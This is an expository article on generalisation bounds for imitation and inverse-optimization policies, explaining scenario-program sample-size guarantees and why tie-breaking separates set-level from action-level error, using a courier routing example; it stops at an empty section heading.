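# Generalisation bounds for imitation policies: from an argmax set that contains the expert's action to a policy that picks it

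## The learning problem and the two kinds of error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of an expert's behaviour, without an explicit statement of the goal. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation it may meet. The records cover only some of those situations. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit, based on the number of recorded decisions, on how often the learned policy can go wrong in new situations. Many policies score the available actions and take the one with the highest score. For these policies, a weaker bound guarantees only that the expert's action usually has the highest score, possibly tied with others, while a stronger bound guarantees that the policy usually takes that action.

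In delivery routing, for example, classical planning minimises time, distance or cost. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* that expert drivers often choose other routes because they also care about good parking spots, narrow streets and slow traffic. These preferences are easier to observe than to write down. In 2021 Amazon published thousands of routes that its drivers had chosen and invited researchers to develop methods that route as the drivers do. The method of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues scored well enough to have placed second among the 48 finalists.

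### Copying actions or inferring preferences

The most direct use of such records is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning, in which the situation is the input, the expert's action is the label, and training lowers the average disagreement between the policy's output and the label over the demonstrations. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses this form.

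Inverse optimization starts from decisions and looks for an objective, or constraints, under which they are optimal or nearly so (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). This reverses ordinary optimization, which computes the best decision for a given objective. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to tasks in which each action affects the situations that follow. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, using the example of a driver who turns right at a particular intersection. Behaviour cloning learns the turn, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features of the driver's routes that would explain it.

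An inferred objective can be used to rank routes that no courier has driven, and it lets the designer build in structure, such as a score that is linear in a few features. But the designer must assume that the expert was optimising something, and the policy must solve an optimisation problem each time it acts. Several objectives can usually produce the same behaviour. This is less of a problem for the guarantees discussed here, which concern the actions a policy takes and do not require recovering the courier's true preferences.

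The two approaches also overlap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version in which a randomness term gives each reward exactly one optimal policy. They prove that, with unlimited data, fitting the reward by a standard min-max criterion is then equivalent to fitting the corresponding policies by maximum likelihood. With finite data, the equivalence still holds if the environment is deterministic. Much of the difference between the approaches therefore lies in which policies the learner considers.

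### Scores, argmax sets and consistent parameters

The definitions below follow the revised version of *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version on an author's website has the same definitions, but some of its theorems and numbering differ.

A context s is everything that is fixed before the expert chooses. For a courier, it includes the day's addresses, the traffic and the time windows. A demonstration is a pair of a context and the action the expert took in it, and T is the number of demonstrations. For each available action a, a feature map ψ(s,a) gives d numbers that describe the action in that context. The linear score is the weighted sum ⟨θ, ψ(s,a)⟩, where θ is a vector of d weights that the learner does not know.

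In an invented example, a route has two features, its driving minutes and its number of stops without legal parking (bad stops). Both lower its score, which is −(minutes + w × bad stops). The courier's true w is 5, so she will drive up to five minutes longer to avoid one bad stop. She can choose route A (60 minutes, 4 bad stops), route B (66 minutes, 2) or route C (80 minutes, 1). Their scores are −80, −76 and −85, so she takes B.

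The learner sees the three routes and her choice, but not w. B scores at least as high as A only if w is at least 3, and at least as high as C only if w is at most 14. The next morning she prefers a route of 50 minutes with 3 bad stops to one of 65 minutes with 1, which lowers the upper limit to 7.5. Every w between 3 and 7.5 explains both choices, so the learner cannot tell from the data whether w is 5 rather than 4 or 7.

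In general notation, the argmax set A_θ(s) contains all actions that share the highest score in context s under θ. The consistency set C_T contains every θ under which each demonstrated action lies in the argmax set of its own context; in the example it is the interval from 3 to 7.5. Chan and colleagues use the name "inverse-feasible set" for the parameters that make a given decision optimal, and C_T is the overlap of these sets across all demonstrations. Fatemi and colleagues write the condition with a suboptimality gap,

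ℓ_θ(s,a) = max over a′ of ⟨θ, ψ(s,a′) − ψ(s,a)⟩,

the amount by which action a falls short of the best score. The gap is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when a belongs to A_θ(s). A parameter is therefore consistent when its gap is zero at all T demonstrations.

Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so if θ is consistent, every positive multiple of θ is too. The zero vector is a worse problem, because it gives every action a score of zero and so is consistent with any data. Fatemi and colleagues avoid both problems by restricting θ to a convex set Θ that excludes the origin and contains at most one vector in each direction. The courier example did the same by fixing the weight on minutes at −1.

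Real problems have many more parameters. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues describe a common routing cost with one weight for each ordered pair of locations, or 2,500 weights for 50 locations. The number of demonstrations that a guarantee requires grows with d.

### Two mismatch probabilities

Suppose the learner settles on an estimate θ̂. To act, it also needs a tie-breaking rule, which picks one action when A_θ̂(s) holds several; in their experiments Fatemi and colleagues take the action with the smallest index. Write a⋆(s) for the expert's action and â(s) for the action the learned policy takes. A fresh context s, from the same source as the training contexts but independent of them, can then reveal two kinds of error:

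- set-level mismatch: P(a⋆(s) ∉ A_θ̂(s)), the probability that the expert's action is outside the learned argmax set;
- action-level mismatch: P(a⋆(s) ≠ â(s)), the probability that the learned policy takes a different action from the expert.

Suppose the learner in the courier example chooses w = 3, which is consistent with both mornings. If a later morning offers 70 minutes with 3 bad stops or 74 minutes with 2, the courier takes the longer route (−84 against −85), but the learner scores the shorter one higher (−79 against −80). The learned argmax set excludes her route, so this morning counts towards the probabilities of both set-level and action-level error. If the first morning's choice recurs instead, routes A and B tie at −72 under w = 3. The argmax set contains the courier's route B, so there is no set-level error, but the smallest-index rule picks A, which is an action-level error.

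Set-level mismatch can never exceed action-level mismatch. Whatever the tie-breaking rule, the policy takes its action from A_θ̂(s). If a⋆(s) is not in that set, the policy cannot take it. Every context that produces a set-level error thus produces an action-level error as well, and so

P(a⋆(s) ∉ A_θ̂(s)) ≤ P(a⋆(s) ≠ â(s)).

The inequality implies that an upper bound on action-level mismatch is also an upper bound on set-level mismatch, and that a lower bound on set-level mismatch is also a lower bound on action-level mismatch. Fatemi and colleagues use the second implication to turn a proof that set-level error must sometimes be large into the same conclusion about actions. An upper bound on set-level mismatch, however, gives no upper bound on action-level mismatch unless something also controls ties. When the learned argmax set holds a single action in almost every context, the two probabilities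 are equal.

### What ε and β measure

Both mismatch probabilities depend on θ̂, and θ̂ depends on which demonstrations the learner happened to receive. A mismatch is therefore itself a random quantity until the data are in. The guarantees have the form "with confidence 1−β, the mismatch is at most ε", or in symbols

P_data( P_fresh context(mismatch) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β.

The error level ε applies to the inner probability, where θ̂ is fixed and only the next context is random. The failure probability β applies to the outer probability, which is taken over the draw of the T training demonstrations.

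Suppose ε is 0.05, β is 0.01, and a thousand delivery firms each collect their own T mornings from the same distribution and train their own policy. In expectation, at least 990 of them get a policy that errs on at most 5% of future mornings, and up to ten may get a worse one. The guarantee does not limit how much worse. A firm also cannot tell from the guarantee whether its own data set was one of the unlucky ones. Testing the policy on more mornings would help it find out, but would not change the policy.

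Learning theorists call this double statement a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Syed and Schapire apply it to imitation in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*: with probability at least 1−δ, the learned classifier's error exceeds that of the best classifier in its class by at most ε. Their δ corresponds to β here. If some policy in the class matches the expert perfectly, the best error is zero and the bound on the mismatch is simply ε.

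A bound on the average mismatch is a weaker kind of assurance. Fatemi and colleagues prove one for their incenter estimator, which makes each demonstrated action beat every alternative by a margin. After N demonstrations, with N at least d, the action-level mismatch averaged over all possible data sets is at most d/(N+1). With ten parameters and 199 demonstrations, that average is at most 5%. The average alone does not distinguish between a case where every data set leads to a policy that errs on one morning in twenty and a case where 95% of data sets lead to a perfect policy and the other 5% to a policy that never agrees with the courier.

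Markov's inequality converts an average into a confidence statement, but it requires many more demonstrations than a direct argument. The average must fall to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 before it alone guarantees that the mismatch stays below 0.05 with confidence 0.99. With ten parameters, the formula then gives 19,999 demonstrations. An argument that works directly on the chance of a bad data set needs only several hundred. Fatemi and colleagues derive their average from such an argument, by adding up the chances of exceeding each possible error level.

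The average is the right quantity for the narrower question of how likely an error is on one future morning, judged before anyone has collected data. The values ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01 guarantee only that this probability is at most 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0595, since the policy might always be wrong in the failed cases. For a firm that will use one trained policy for a year, the confidence statement is more useful than the average.

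### The standing assumptions

The basic guarantees rest on four assumptions, including that the training contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the fresh context comes from the same distribution. Parcels left over from yesterday make today's context partly dependent on yesterday's, and moving to another city changes the distribution. In tasks with many successive decisions, the decisions within a single run are not independent samples. Syed and Schapire start from separate runs of the task and treat the t-th decision of each run as one independent sample.

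The expert must also be noiseless, meaning that the learner's model contains some θ⋆ under which the expert takes the best action every time. The courier must therefore have no lapses, and the features must capture everything that affects her choices, or at least enough to reproduce them. Statisticians call such a problem realizable or well-specified. The consistency set then always contains θ⋆ and so is never empty, whereas a single lapse in the records can leave no consistent parameter.

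The expert's best action must be unique in every context, because otherwise θ⋆ alone would not determine "the expert's action". Fatemi and colleagues note in the earlier version that their bounds do not need uniqueness if one redefines an error as a context in which the expert's and the learner's argmax sets have no action in common, which is a lenient, set-level definition.

Finally, the score must be linear in θ, but it need not be linear in quantities the courier would recognise. A feature may be the square of the driving time or, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remark about their own linear model, the output of a pretrained network. Because the score is linear in θ, each comparison between a demonstrated action and an alternative becomes one linear inequality in θ. Every new demonstration adds inequalities of this kind, which can only remove points from the consistency set and always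 leave it convex.

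## How the number of demonstrations bounds set-level error

Treating each demonstration as a random constraint on θ gives a bound on set-level error. Optimization theorists had already worked out how often a solution that satisfies T random constraints violates the next one, and Fatemi and colleagues apply this result to inverse optimization. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters d and to 1/ε, but only slowly as the failure probability β shrinks.

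### From demonstrations to a scenario program

On the first morning of the courier example, the choice of route B limited w to between 3 and 14. Because both limits come from the same demonstration, they form a single constraint. In general notation, demonstration t imposes the constraint

ℓ_θ(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0,

which is the earlier consistency condition, since the suboptimality gap is never negative. The gap is the largest of several linear functions of θ, one for each available action, and is therefore convex in θ. A context with a million possible routes still contributes only one constraint, which is why the number of actions does not appear in the bound.

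The learner also needs a rule for choosing one parameter from the consistency set. It minimises a convex function J:

minimise J(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to ℓ_θ(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T.

In optimization theory, a scenario program is a convex problem whose constraints are random samples. In their experiments, Fatemi and colleagues set J to the squared length of θ and Θ to the set of vectors whose weights sum to one. In the courier example, minimising J(w) = w² gives w = 3, the smallest value consistent with both mornings.

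The learner fixes J in advance and uses it to pick one consistent parameter. J need not reflect anything about the expert, and the guarantee covers only the parameter picked this way. If a manager looks at the interval from 3 to 7.5 and picks 6 by hand, the theorem below does not apply to that choice. (Bounds that cover every consistent parameter at once come up later, with the question of how many demonstrations are necessary.) The theorem also requires the learner to solve the program exactly. Fatemi and colleagues tested an iterative method that takes less computation, and its error in simulations was similar. But it may still be outside the consistency set after a finite number of steps, so they cannot apply the bound to it.

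A fresh context has a constraint that the program did not include. The learned θ̂ violates this constraint when ℓ_θ̂(s, a⋆(s)) > 0, which means the expert's action scores below the best action and so lies outside the learned argmax set. The set-level error in the courier example was such a violation, because the expert's choice requires w to be at least 4 and the learner had w = 3. The probability that θ̂ violates a fresh constraint, which scenario theorists call the violation probability V(θ̂), therefore equals the set-level mismatch.

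### The case of a single weight

When only one weight, w, is unknown, a short calculation shows how the number of demonstrations bounds the mismatch. Each morning gives a lower and an upper limit for w, and the courier's true value of 5 always lies between them. A learner that takes the smallest w consistent with its data therefore picks the highest lower limit in that data. This value is never above 5, so it never exceeds a new morning's upper limit. The learner errs only when a new morning's lower limit is above all those in the data.

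A morning is demanding if its lower limit is among the highest share ε of all possible mornings (ignoring ties). If the data contain at least one demanding morning, the learned w is high enough that at most a share ε of future mornings can contradict it. The mismatch can therefore exceed ε only if none of the T demonstrations is a demanding morning, which has probability (1−ε)^T. For ε = 0.01, this probability first falls below 0.05 at T = 299.

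The argument holds however the lower limits are distributed, because 299 independent draws will probably include at least one of the most demanding 1% of mornings.

### The theorem and its conditions

The general result comes from engineering design, where a structure such as a truss may have to satisfy a constraint for each of infinitely many possible conditions. Solving such a problem in full is often too hard. The engineer can instead draw a finite sample of conditions, solve the problem for those, and ask how often the solution fails under the rest. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), answered this question for convex problems with d variables. In the notation used here, their theorem states that

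P_data( V(θ̂) > ε ) ≤ Σ C(T,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(T−i), with i running from 0 to d−1,

where C(T,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of T. The right-hand side is the probability that a coin which lands heads with probability ε shows fewer than d heads in T tosses. For d = 1 it reduces to (1−ε)^T, as in the single-weight example. It does not depend on J, the features or the distribution of contexts, so the learner does not need to know that distribution.

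The theorem requires that the draws be independent and come from one distribution, and that J and the constraints be convex in θ. The linear score guarantees convex constraints. If θ stood for all the weights of a neural network, the constraints would generally not be convex and the theorem would not apply.

For every possible sample, the feasible set must also have a nonempty interior, and J must have exactly one minimiser on it. If the expert is noiseless, the feasible set is never empty, because θ⋆ satisfies every constraint the data can contain. If each context also offers finitely many actions, the set has a nonempty interior, because θ⋆ gives the expert's action a strictly higher score than each alternative, and so do all parameters close enough to θ⋆. A strictly convex J that grows without limit in every direction has exactly one minimiser. Campi and Garatti show that if several solutions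 tie, the result still holds for the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

The bound can fail without the feasibility condition, and Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, gives a counterexample. The problem is to minimise a number x, where each random constraint is either x ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ x ≤ −1, with equal probability. Two draws conflict half the time, and then no solution exists. Otherwise they are the same, and the solution violates the next constraint with probability 0.5. The probability of obtaining a solution with a violation probability above 0.4 is therefore 0.5, but the formula with d = 1 and T = 2 gives an upper bound of 0.6² = 0.36. Calafiore repairs the bound for such cases by replacing d with d+1.

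The formula is slightly conservative for the scenario program above. Θ is convex and contains at most one vector in each direction, so it lies within a hyperplane, leaving at most d−1 free coordinates. The courier example has two features but only one free weight. The interior condition also refers to these free coordinates. Fatemi and colleagues use d throughout, which can only make the requirement stricter.

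To turn the theorem into a requirement on the data, let N(ε,β) be the smallest n for which

Σ C(n,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(n−i) ≤ β, with i again running from 0 to d−1.

By Proposition 2.1 of Fatemi and colleagues, if T ≥ N(ε,β), the set-level mismatch of θ̂ is at most ε with probability at least 1−β over the draw of the demonstrations. The proposition's formulas are the same in both versions of their paper.

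### Why the number of parameters appears

The role of d comes from the fact that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many constraints it contains. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution. In the courier example, the solution w = 3 depends only on the first morning. The second morning lowered the upper limit to 7.5, but without it the smallest consistent value would still be 3. With two free parameters, a typical solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where two constraints meet, and removing all the others would not move it.

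Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program had d+1 support constraints. Removing each one in turn would allow a solution with a lower J, giving d+1 better points. A hyperplane separates the optimum from all of these points. The line segment from the optimum to each better point crosses the hyperplane at a point that satisfies every constraint except possibly the one whose removal produced that better point. These d+1 crossing points lie in a space of d−1 dimensions, so by Radon's theorem they split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap.

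A point in the overlap satisfies every constraint. Constraint k can exclude only the k-th crossing point, so every point in the group that doesn't contain that crossing point satisfies constraint k. The overlap point is a mixture of points from that group, so it satisfies constraint k too. Because J is convex, the overlap point also has a lower J than the supposed optimum, which is impossible.

Calafiore and Campi combine this fact with a symmetry argument. Given T+1 demonstrations instead of T, one can set each aside in turn, solve the program with the other T, and check whether the solution violates the constraint set aside. Removing a constraint that is not a support constraint of the full problem, with all T+1 constraints, leaves the solution unchanged, and that solution satisfies the removed constraint. Only support constraints can therefore fail the check, so at most d of the T+1 checks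 fail.

All T+1 contexts are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to fail. The probability that the last one fails is therefore at most d/(T+1). But this is the probability that a policy trained on T demonstrations errs on a fresh context, averaged over all possible data sets:

E[V(θ̂)] ≤ d/(T+1).

With ten parameters and 1,568 demonstrations, the average set-level mismatch is thus at most 10/1,569, or about 0.64%.

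### From an average to a confidence level

In 2005 Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality to turn their bound on the average error into a confidence statement, which requires T ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 demonstrations. For ten parameters, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.00001, that is about 100 million. A later bound, C(T,d)(1−ε)^(T−d), reduced the number to 8,675, and Campi and Garatti's theorem reduces it to 2,942.

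The theorem also gives the full distribution of the mismatch. Its proof starts with problems that have exactly d support constraints with probability one, which Campi and Garatti call fully supported. Let F(α) be the probability that a solution computed from d demonstrations has a violation probability of at most α. If we draw m ≥ d demonstrations, exactly one group of d supports the solution, and by symmetry each of the C(m,d) groups is equally likely to be the one.

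The first d demonstrations are the supporting group when their solution also satisfies the other m−d constraints. If their solution has violation probability α, this happens with probability (1−α)^(m−d). Averaging over α gives the probability for one group, and the probabilities for all groups must add up to one:

C(m,d) ∫ (1−α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1, for every m ≥ d, with α running from 0 to 1.

Only the distribution F(α) = α^d satisfies all of these equations. In the single-weight example, the mismatch after one morning is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

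With F known, the probability of a mismatch above ε after T demonstrations is

P_data( V(θ̂) > ε ) = C(T,d) ∫ (1−α)^(T−d) d α^(d−1) dα, with α running from ε to 1,

and repeated integration by parts turns the right-hand side into the sum in the theorem. The leave-one-out argument used symmetry at a single sample size. This proof uses it at every sample size, which gives enough equations to determine the whole distribution. Integrating the sum over all values of ε gives back the average d/(T+1), since each of the d terms contributes 1/(T+1).

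For fully supported problems the theorem holds with equality, and for all others the sum is an upper limit. Campi and Garatti illustrate the difference with 1,650 random points in a plane. The narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains all the points has three parameters (its slope, height and width), and finding it is a fully supported problem. The strip covers at least 99% of the distribution with probability almost exactly 1 − 0.00001. The smallest disk that contains all the points also has three parameters, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine it alone, so 1 − 0.00001 is only a lower limit on the probability that the disk covers at least 99% of the distribution. A program with fewer support constraints than parameters can therefore do better than the formula's bound, and a later section on held-out demonstrations covers bounds that use the observed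 number of support constraints.

The proof also has to handle repeated constraints. If the same morning occurs twice in the data, removing either copy leaves the solution unchanged, so neither copy counts as a support constraint, even when the two together determine the solution. Campi and Garatti shift each constraint by a small random amount, prove the bound for the shifted problem, and then let the shifts shrink to zero. This step requires the feasible set to have a nonempty interior.

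### A simpler formula

N(ε,β) has no simple closed form, although a computer can find it quickly. Fatemi and colleagues therefore also give an explicit bound. If T is at least 2(d + log(1/β)), then with probability at least 1−β the set-level mismatch is at most

(2/T)(d + log(1/β)),

where log is the natural logarithm.

To derive it, let X be the number of heads in T tosses of the coin with probability ε. Its mean is μ = Tε, and the sum in the theorem equals P(X ≤ d−1). The Chernoff bound limits how likely a binomial count is to fall well below its mean:

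P(X ≤ (1−δ)μ) ≤ exp(−δ²μ/2), for δ between 0 and 1.

Choosing δ so that (1−δ)μ = d−1 gives

P(X ≤ d−1) ≤ exp(−(μ−d+1)²/(2μ)).

The right-hand side is at most β if (μ−d+1)²/(2μ) is at least log(1/β). Expanding the square gives μ/2 − (d−1) + (d−1)²/(2μ), and the last term is never negative, so it is enough that μ/2 − (d−1) ≥ log(1/β). The choice μ = 2(d + log(1/β)) satisfies this with a margin of 1. Since μ = Tε, this gives ε = 2(d + log(1/β))/T. If T is smaller than the condition allows, this ε exceeds 1 and the bound holds trivially, because a probability is at most 1.

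Each simplification of the bound increases the number of demonstrations required. Calafiore's version keeps d−1 in place of d, which removes the margin of 1. He also gives a sharper formula that solves the quadratic inequality instead of dropping a term. For ten parameters, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the simple bound of Fatemi and colleagues requires 2,600 demonstrations, Calafiore's simple version 2,400 and his sharper formula 1,993. The exact condition requires 1,568. The simple formula shows how the requirement grows, but computing N(ε,β) itself is better for planning data collection.

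### How many demonstrations different guarantees require

Observing the courier on 1,568 mornings is enough for a firm with ten parameters to be 95% confident that the learned argmax set will miss the courier's route on at most 1% of future mornings. The table shows how many mornings are enough when the number of parameters, the confidence level or the error rate changes.

| Parameters d | Error level ε | Failure probability β | Exact N(ε,β) | Simple bound |
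|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,568 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,874 | 2,922 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 2,942 | 4,303 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 311 | 520 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 15,702 | 25,992 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2,784 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 11,691 | 20,600 |

Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.00001 makes a bad data set 5,000 times less likely but less than doubles the number of demonstrations needed. This is because β appears only inside a logarithm in the simple formula, so dividing it by ten always adds about 4.6/ε demonstrations. Calafiore therefore suggests that users can set β as low as one in a billion. With that β and five parameters, his table gives 301 samples for ε = 0.1, 3,134 for ε = 0.01 and 31,459 for ε = 0.001.

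Accuracy has a larger effect on the number of demonstrations required, because each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies that number by about ten. Increasing the number of parameters d from 10 to 100 multiplies it by about 7.5, and for large d it grows almost in proportion to d.

A very small β can make the guarantee look safer than it is, because the chance that one of the standing assumptions fails is probably far greater than one in a billion, and no choice of β reduces it. Beyond some point, the firm gains more by using extra demonstrations to lower ε than to lower β.

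The number of demonstrations is often already fixed, and the bound then gives the error level that number supports. A firm with 500 mornings, ten parameters and β = 0.05 can guarantee a set-level mismatch of at most about 3.1% with the exact condition, or 5.2% with the simple formula.

### Fewer demonstrations than parameters

If T is smaller than d, the sum in the theorem includes every possible number of heads from 0 to T, so it equals 1 for every ε below 1. It therefore cannot fall to any β below 1, which leaves only the trivial guarantee ε = 1. The bound on the average, d/(T+1), is also useless because it is at least 1.

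Increasing T to d barely improves the guarantee, because the sum is then 1 − ε^d. With ten parameters and β = 0.05, the smallest error level that ten demonstrations can guarantee is about 99.5%. This figure is exact for fully supported problems, where the mismatch after d demonstrations has distribution function α^d, which is concentrated near 1 when d is large. With so few constraints, θ̂ is largely determined by J rather than the data, and the expert's action in a new context can easily fall outside its argmax set.

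A policy trained on fewer demonstrations than parameters may still perform well, since the theorem has to hold for every distribution of contexts, including the worst. But for some realistic models, the theorem requires too many demonstrations to give a useful guarantee. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the routing cost function with 2,500 weights would need about 258,000 demonstrations, far more than the thousands of routes Amazon published. With a few features that apply to every street, such as driving time and legal parking, a few thousand routes would be enough if those features explain the drivers' choices.

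## Why containing the expert's action is not the same as choosing it

With enough demonstrations, the learned argmax set usually contains the expert's action, but a policy has to take a single action. It departs from the expert if the learned argmax set excludes the expert's action, or if the set includes that action and the tie-breaking rule picks another. Both cannot happen in the same context, so the probabilities add up:

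P(a⋆(s) ≠ â(s)) = P(a⋆(s) ∉ A_θ̂(s)) + P(a⋆(s) ∈ A_θ̂(s) and â(s) ≠ a⋆(s)).

The scenario theorem bounds the first term on the right, the set-level mismatch. It does not bound the second term, the tie error, because the constraint ℓ_θ(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 holds whether the demonstrated action has the highest score alone or ties for it. A rule that picks at random among k tied actions misses the expert's action with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two actions and 90% for ten.

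### An estimate that is never wrong about the set

Fatemi and colleagues show how large the tie error can be with an example that appears in both versions of their paper. The context s is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. An action is a point (a₁, a₂) in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and its features are ψ(s,a) = (a₁, a₂, s·a₂). The expert's parameter is θ⋆ = (1, −1, 2), so the expert's score is

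a₁ + (2s − 1)a₂.

In context 0 this is a₁ − a₂, and the only best action is (1, −1). In context 1 it is a₁ + a₂, and the only best action is (1, 1).

Suppose the learner's estimate is θ̂ = (1, 0, 0). The learned score is then a₁ alone, and every action with a₁ = 1 achieves the maximum. The learned argmax set is therefore the whole right-hand edge of the square in both contexts. It always contains the expert's action, so the set-level mismatch is exactly zero. The action-level mismatch depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule:

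| Tie-breaking rule | Action in context 0 | Action in context 1 | Action-level mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest a₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| Smallest a₂ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1/2 |
| Point closest to the origin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Uniformly random point on the edge | almost never a corner | almost never a corner | 1 |
| a₂ = −1 in context 0, a₂ = 1 in context 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

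A fixed rule that ignores the context is wrong at least half the time, because the expert's two actions differ. The rule in the last row is never wrong, but a designer could write it only if they already knew what the expert does.

An ordinary learner can arrive at this estimate. Suppose it fixes the first weight at 1, as the courier example fixed the weight on minutes, and then picks the shortest vector consistent with the data. The expert always chooses a₁ = 1, so (1, 0, 0) is consistent with every data set the expert can produce. Every other vector with first weight 1 is longer, so the learner picks (1, 0, 0) however many demonstrations it sees.

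The outcome also depends on how the learner normalises the weights. If they must sum to one, as in the experiments of Fatemi and colleagues, the shortest consistent vector is (1/2, 0, 1/2) once context 0 has appeared. With this estimate, the correct action is the only best action in context 1, but every action on the edge is still tied for best in context 0. The mismatch stays at 1/2 under the "largest a₂" rule and falls to zero under the "smallest a₂" rule. The normalisation and the tie-breaking rule together decide whether the policy is perfect or wrong half the time, although neither contains any information about the expert.

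Any estimate with θ₁ > 0, θ₂ < 0 and θ₂ + θ₃ > 0 makes the expert's action the only best one in both contexts. Ties appear only on the boundary of the consistency set, where one of these inequalities becomes an equality. The revised version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper concludes that the learner should choose an estimate away from the boundary by requiring a margin. The earlier version also attributes the problem to the features varying in too few directions.

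### Parameters and rewards that make everything optimal

The zero vector is the extreme case. Its argmax set contains every available action, so the set-level mismatch is zero before the learner has seen any data, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines which action the policy picks. If that rule picks at random from 15 actions, the policy would disagree with the expert about 93% of the time.

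We can treat θ as a classifier that accepts actions in the argmax set and rejects all others. Demonstrations contain only actions it should accept, which Fatemi and colleagues call one-sided supervision. A classifier that accepts every action therefore makes no error on them.

Excluding the zero vector from Θ does not exclude every parameter of this sort. Suppose the courier's features included the day's temperature, which is the same for every route. A parameter with all its weight on temperature is nonzero, but it gives every route the same score each morning, so it is consistent with any records.

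The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner looks for a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all such reward functions. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. In every state, the policy's action must lead to next states whose expected value is at least as high as under any other action. If the reward is the same everywhere, all states have the same value, so every policy meets the condition with equality. A reward of zero everywhere is thus always a solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so Ng and Russell treat choosing among the solutions as a separate optimisation problem.

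More demonstrations would not remove these solutions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### When ties occur on new contexts

In many problems ties have probability zero, and the set-level bound is then already an action-level bound. Suppose there are finitely many actions. Two of them, a and a′, tie under θ̂ when

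⟨θ̂, ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a′)⟩ = 0,

which means that the difference between their features lies on the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to θ̂. If that difference varies continuously, in the sense that it has a probability density over all d dimensions, it falls on any particular hyperplane with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of actions, so the probability that any pair ties is zero as well.

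The argument requires θ̂ to be nonzero and fixed before the fresh context is drawn. We can treat θ̂ as fixed because the fresh context is independent of the training data.

The simulations of Fatemi and colleagues meet this condition. Each context is a matrix of independent random numbers between −3 and 3, and multiplying it by each of 15 fixed action vectors gives that action's features. Apart from rounding, no two actions tie on a fresh context, so the smallest-index rule is never needed. Ties therefore cannot explain why the incenter estimator had the lowest error in these simulations, although Fatemi and colleagues suggest that its margin reduces them. A more likely reason is that the incenter lies deeper inside the consistency set, where a new demonstration is less likely to contradict it.

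Even with continuous contexts, a learner often has ties on its training data because its estimate usually satisfies some constraints with equality. In those training contexts, the demonstrated action ties with an alternative, as route B did with route A under w = 3. These ties do no harm if the exact trade-off never recurs, but with discrete contexts it can recur often.

Suppose that 30% of the courier's mornings require w to be at least 3, as the first morning did, and that the rest require less. After 13 mornings, there is a 99% chance that the learner has seen at least one such morning. If it has, choosing the smallest consistent w gives w = 3, and its set-level mismatch stays at zero from then on. But the learner still ties on 30% of future mornings, and if the list always puts the shorter route first, the smallest-index rule gets all of them wrong. The action-level mismatch therefore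 stays at 30%, however many more mornings the firm records.

The learner could avoid some of these errors by checking its records for the same context and repeating the courier's choice. This does not help on a new morning when one route takes 70 minutes with 4 bad stops and the other takes 76 minutes with 2. The context is new, but the differences in minutes and stops are the same as between A and B, so the two routes tie again.

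When the actions form a continuous set, there are infinitely many pairs, and the argument about adding up zero probabilities no longer applies. A linear score on a square or another flat-sided shape reaches its maximum either at one corner or along a whole edge or face, and random contexts do not necessarily prevent ties along an edge or face. If s in the example above were a random number between 0 and 1 instead of 0 or 1, the expert would still always choose a₁ = 1, and the estimate (1, 0, 0) would still be consistent and tie along the whole edge. The feature difference between the two right-hand corners, (0, 2, 2s), varies with s, but its first component is always zero, so it is always perpendicular to the estimate.

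Similarly, zero weights cause ties because the policy ignores the corresponding features. If the courier's learner had w = 0, any two routes with equal driving times would tie, which would happen regularly if the firm recorded times in whole minutes. Methods designed to produce sparse estimates, in which most weights are zero, carry this risk.

A designer can check for ties without asking the expert for anything. The tie error is at most the probability that the learned argmax set contains more than one action, which depends only on θ̂ and the contexts. The firm can run its policy on a few thousand unlabelled mornings and count the ties. If there are almost none, the set-level guarantee applies almost unchanged to the action the policy picks.

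### Experts with several correct actions

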